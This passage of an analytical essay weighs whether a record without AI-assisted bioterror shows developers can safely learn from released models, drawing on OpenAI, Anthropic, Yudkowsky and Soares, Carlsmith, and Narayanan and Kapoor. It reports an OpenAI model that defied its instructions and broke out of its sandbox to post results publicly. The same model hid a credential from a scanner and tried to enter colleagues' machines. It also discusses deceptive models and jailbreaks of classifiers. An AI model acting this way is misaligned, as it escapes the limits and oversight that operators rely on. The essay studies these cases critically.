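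Anthropic concludes from the five cases that developers should offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. It has an interest in that conclusion, because its own products are already moving in that direction. That does not make the cases false, and the conclusion is reasonable. But outsiders cannot check it against the evidence, because Anthropic has withheld most of the details to protect the scientists and avoid spreading dangerous information.

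Police see different information, and they usually see it later. A lawyer told Levenson that prosecutors now regularly use chat histories as evidence, and that suspects often ask chatbots surprisingly direct questions because they assume nobody will read them. But police are unlikely to find out about a plot that someone abandoned without telling anyone.

Police and AI companies have each found a few worrying people, but the public record shows almost no one found by both. If the Wall Street Journal's account is complete, OpenAI reported none of its poison and bioweapon cases to the authorities, so Indian police presumably found the Hyderabad doctor without its help. The small overlap suggests that there are many more such people whom neither has found. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then fish again. If few fish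 in the second catch are marked, the lake must hold many more than anyone has caught.

So little overlap would suggest that many plotters remain unseen only if both groups came from the same population. Anthropic found scientists at state institutions, while police mostly arrest terrorists and people who want to kill a relative, so the groups would overlap little even if Anthropic and the police had each found nearly everyone they were looking for. A better test would be for OpenAI to give investigators its records of banned users, so they could see how many the police already knew about for other reasons.

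## Does the record support learning safely from released systems?

Eighteen months without a mass-casualty attack are modest evidence that companies can handle misuse by releasing models step by step behind safeguards and fixing the weaknesses that users expose. This record gives almost no reason to think people could learn in the same way from an AI system able to escape human control, because as far as anyone knows, no company has released one.

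### The argument for releasing and learning

An optimist could argue from the record like this:

1. AI models reached a level of ability that their developers feared was dangerous.
2. The developers released those models widely.
3. No catastrophe followed.
4. The developers learned from the release and used the lessons to make their models safer.
5. So they can handle the next level in the same way.

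OpenAI is the best-known defender of learning from release. It wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that real-world use had helped it develop more precise rules against misuse, and that society needs time to adjust to stronger AI. In a later post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump. The only way to prepare for such a jump would be to practise by treating today's weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious uses. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because it can learn something from each release about the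 next one.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a model cannot reliably recognise misuse, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user does next. They argue that the main defences therefore have to be elsewhere, which for biological weapons means where people buy materials and sellers screen orders. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says of our preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

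None of these statements cites the absence of attacks as evidence of safety. Fortune (2025) covered OpenAI's post on safety and alignment in early March 2025, more than two months before the release of Opus 4, so OpenAI could not have been drawing on what happened after that release. It based its argument on gradual progress. Kapoor and Narayanan returned to misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they argue from the balance between attackers and defenders and from society's ability to withstand harm. They point out that an attacker, unlike a business, can use a new ability without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. The numbered argument combines their ideas with a record that they do not cite, so its weaknesses may not apply to their own arguments.

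### The single-try premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the world to stop building ever stronger AI, worry about a different kind of failure. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal", meaning the first try with a system that could kill everyone if it chose to.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have to align an AI system, which means giving it aims that fit what people want, before it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction, and that the alignment then has to hold once it has that power. Developers can run as many tests as they like beforehand, but none can reproduce the conditions the system will face once it has that power. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with making a colleague called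 Bob the dictator of a country. You could first test him as mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that experience with weaker systems still has value, contrary to a common reading of this point. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) One of his examples is the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe. Its engineers had earlier probes to learn from, could test equipment on Earth and knew the relevant physics very well. They lost contact with it after eleven months, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had slowly leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The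 earlier learning brought the mission close to success but was not enough, and nobody could reach the probe to fix the valve.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), ties the critical try to the first moment when an AI system could disempower all humans if it tried. He notes that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a test you couldn't learn from if it went wrong, yet nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly fine. The single-try premise is therefore not enough to show that disaster is likely without a second claim, that people cannot learn enough from safer situations to make failure improbable. Carlsmith also thinks that keeping people and their defences strong enough might prevent any one system from ever reaching such a position, but he is less hopeful about preventing a group of AI systems from reaching it together.

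### What misuse can show about loss of control

OpenAI and Yudkowsky disagree less about learning from released systems than their slogans suggest. Both accept that lessons from earlier models are useful, and OpenAI concedes that they are "not definitive for future systems". They disagree about how much of what is learned would still apply to a system that could take control.

Gradual AI progress helps people learn safely from released systems only if it is slow enough for them to notice what has gone wrong and correct it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the German invasion of France in 1940. The Germans came through the Ardennes forest gradually, one battalion after another, but the French could not study the first battalion and rebuild their fortifications before the next arrived. Whether AI progress is slow enough depends on how fast AI develops and how fast people respond, and a count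 of attacks measures neither.

The absence of attacks concerns misuse, where a person has the harmful aim and a model provides some of the help. In a loss of control, the AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, and they can no longer stop it. Whether or not the single-try premise is true, we should expect no takeover in the period before some system is capable of one, so the record fits both possibilities equally well. If a chatbot had helped someone carry out an attack that killed a hundred people, that would not have confirmed the premise, because the survivors could have investigated and changed the safeguards.

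Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. If that comparison is right, researchers would learn about the risk by studying how AI systems behave when they have the chance to act against their instructions, not by counting poisonings and epidemics.

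The record on misuse is indirectly relevant to systems that act on their own, for two reasons. The companies that have to notice and correct misuse would also have to do so for a system acting on its own, so their candour and willingness to stop matter in both cases. Misuse also involves irreversible steps. Anthropic can retrain a classifier within days of learning about a jailbreak, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Learning from release therefore works much better for a model that stays on its developer's computers. OpenAI says that developers who share a model's parameters should first consider how a malicious person could modify it.

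### Did the lessons require release?

The optimist's first premise, that people feared the models were dangerous, is true but supports the argument less than it seems to. The early models were probably not dangerous in the hands of beginners, so releasing them mostly tested how companies handle models that could not yet do what people feared. The second premise also needs qualifying, because the companies released the models behind filters and restricted some of the strongest.

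Whether the developers learned from release depends on the lesson. The table takes five that matter here.

| Lesson | How people learned it | Did it need public release? |
|---|---|---|
| How rarely the newest classifiers flag ordinary conversations | A silent trial on real traffic | Yes |
| How scientists in blocked countries reached Claude | Investigations of live accounts | Yes |
| Which jailbreaks beat the classifiers | Paid testers and outside experts | Mostly not |
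| How little unfiltered models helped beginners in a laboratory | The Cambridge trial | No |
| How a model built for very long tasks got around its restrictions | Limited use inside OpenAI | No |

Releasing models seems to have taught companies most about the people who use them. Volunteers who attack a filter for a reward are a poor guide to who will misuse a model or how they will reach it. Before Anthropic investigated the chikungunya accounts, it would have been hard to predict that a business would send the questions Claude refused to a competitor's model. Controlled trials are usually better for learning what a model can do, because researchers know who had access and can compare them with people who did not.

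The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods. During one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal chat channel. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its work publicly. In another case it disguised a security credential so that an automatic scanner would not recognise it.

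OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access.

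OpenAI writes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience supports the claim that tests before deployment miss things. But this deployment was monitored and inside the company, so it is better evidence for going slowly than for releasing widely. OpenAI had earlier listed options like this for systems too risky to release, including giving access only to trusted users, or releasing tools made by an AI system but not the system itself.

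Even this small failure could not be fully undone. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the method. The leaked method was a better way to train a small language model and did no obvious harm, but a dangerous method would have spread just as easily.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying too heavily on limited access. They think open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so a restriction delays access only briefly and helps little unless people use that time to strengthen their defences. They also propose asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI help, to find gaps in screening. This would provide some of the knowledge that optimists hope to gain from release, without waiting for someone to attempt an attack.

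### Does safety at one level predict safety at the next?

The estimated risk of the next release depends heavily on how we count past ones. A crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of another success, after n successes and no failures, at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Developers have made declarations about nine models since May 2025. If we count each as a separate success, the chance that the next release leads to no attack is 10/11, or about 91%. If we count all nine as one success at a single level of ability, the chance is only 2/3. Neither number deserves much trust, because the rule assumes that the next trial is like the previous ones, and people disagree about how much a stronger model differs from earlier models.

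OpenAI's sandbox incident is some direct evidence that a good safety record may not carry over to later models. According to the company, earlier models that ran into such restrictions stopped and returned to the user. Their record looked good partly because they had failed to find any weaknesses to exploit and gave up early. When OpenAI built a more persistent model, it could no longer rely on the model giving up. The same could happen with weapons if beginners have been harmless mainly because they could not finish the laboratory work.

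Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system's good record at low stakes is evidence of how it will behave at high stakes, because organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved itself on lesser ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job.

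This is convincing for systems that make mistakes openly, but much less so for a system that can tell when people are testing it, like the mock dictator Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as an important engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve its detection as well. They may be right, but they are predicting the results of unfinished research, and the absence of bioterrorism so far isn't evidence for or against that prediction.

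A record of attacks also leaves out what models do when nobody tells them to do harm. In one of the replayed cases that OpenAI's new safeguards missed, the model detected that a computing resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines assigned to the same user. It also tried, for no good reason and without success, to get into machines belonging to other OpenAI employees. OpenAI judged the incident minor and found the problem while access was still limited, which counts in favour of testing and learning. But a count of attacks would never have included the incident, because it was the model's own conduct and not a user's misuse.

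### When people mistake luck for success

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, largely by chance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people, including students, NASA employees and NASA contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both much more highly than the one who had failed.

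In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If companies react the same way, a company could keep writing that it cannot rule out a danger while its staff worry a little less after each uneventful release.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows how this can go wrong. Foam came off during launch and struck the shuttle, which broke up during its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, foam had also struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, and luck prevented a disaster each time.

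If every such strike had the same 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, the probability of seven safe returns in a row was 0.9⁷, or 48%. If the chance was 1%, the probability was 93%. Seven safe returns were therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk. At the usual 95% confidence level, they could not even rule out a one in three chance of disaster on the next strike. But they looked like a good record, which made it easy to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

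*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why near misses sometimes lead people to act rather than become complacent. Interpretation matters a great deal. According to the paper's abstract, people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks afterwards. Schneier reproduces the abstract in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Many man-made disasters follow near misses, and *Lessons learned in blood* (Tinsley, 2023) attributes the failure to learn from them partly to basic psychology, so replacing bad leaders would not entirely solve the problem.

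Most of the past eighteen months was probably not a near miss. If nobody tried to carry out an attack, luck didn't prevent one. But a company may be unable to tell an uneventful release from a lucky one. Suppose a user whom OpenAI banned for asking about poisons was serious, and gave up because he fell ill or ran out of money. That would have been a near miss, but OpenAI would have recorded only a dangerous user and a successful ban.

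An organisation may also record few near misses because it has stopped looking for them. BYU News describes research by Peter Madsen which found that NASA was better at recording near misses when its leaders acted on what they said about safety and stressed the importance of a project. Columbia flew when NASA was reporting few near misses. Anthropic's publication of its five biology cases is therefore a good sign about Anthropic, and a developer that publishes no such cases has not shown that its models are safer.

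Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, feared that the company was drifting towards this kind of complacency. Fortune reported his objection that OpenAI's post on safety and alignment biases the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI has since been more cautious than he predicted, at least in biology. Four months later it put stronger safeguards on ChatGPT agent, while admitting that it had no definitive evidence of danger. It also paused access in response to the sandbox incident, which is presumably how Dillon and Tinsley would want an organisation to treat a near miss.

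### What optimists can say in reply

Optimists can point out that developers did learn from released systems. Anthropic made its classifiers harder to beat and discovered routes of misuse that it could then start to close. These lessons should carry over fairly well to stronger models, because most classifiers are separate from the model they protect and some of the same people try to get past them after each release. For misuse of hosted models, then, it is reasonable to conclude that developers can learn safely from released systems, as long as each new model is only slightly more capable and the safeguards keep up. That conclusion is weaker if a new model helps a different kind of attacker, such as a trained scientist who needs only a few answers.

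They can also point out that people have often expected more harm from new technology than it caused. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and companies have since released vastly stronger models. Kapoor and Narayanan add older examples. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The American government also tried to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have used them well.

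This history is a good reason to lower one's initial estimate of the danger, but it includes real harms as well as false alarms. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and that dynamite was followed by widespread terrorism. With AI, forecasters overestimated how much the models of 2025 would help beginners in the laboratory, but they also underestimated how soon models would match virologists on written tests, so considering only the first error would make someone too relaxed about the risk.

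The optimists' best reply is that if an attack would have counted as evidence that releasing these models was dangerous, the absence of one has to count as evidence that it was safe. Probability theory requires this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, you think there is a 30% chance the released models are dangerous. You expect a 5% chance of an attack within eighteen months if they are, and 0.5% if they are not. An attack would raise your 30% to 81%, and eighteen months without one should lower it to 29%. With these numbers, it would be unreasonable to keep your estimate at exactly 30% or to lower it to 5%.

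The record supports the optimists' view by that one percentage point, and will support it by more as years without an attack add up. However, some of what people learn about older models goes out of date as stronger ones replace them.

No record of safe behaviour by weaker systems would satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, but they do describe what could. They say engineers occasionally get something right on the first try when they have robust tools and strong theories that predict how it will behave. They also think small anomalies deserve more weight than a long list of successes. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but it got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and that error was one of the few hints that the theory would fail at very high speeds. By that standard, one model that spends an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox deserves more attention than a great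 many uneventful conversations.
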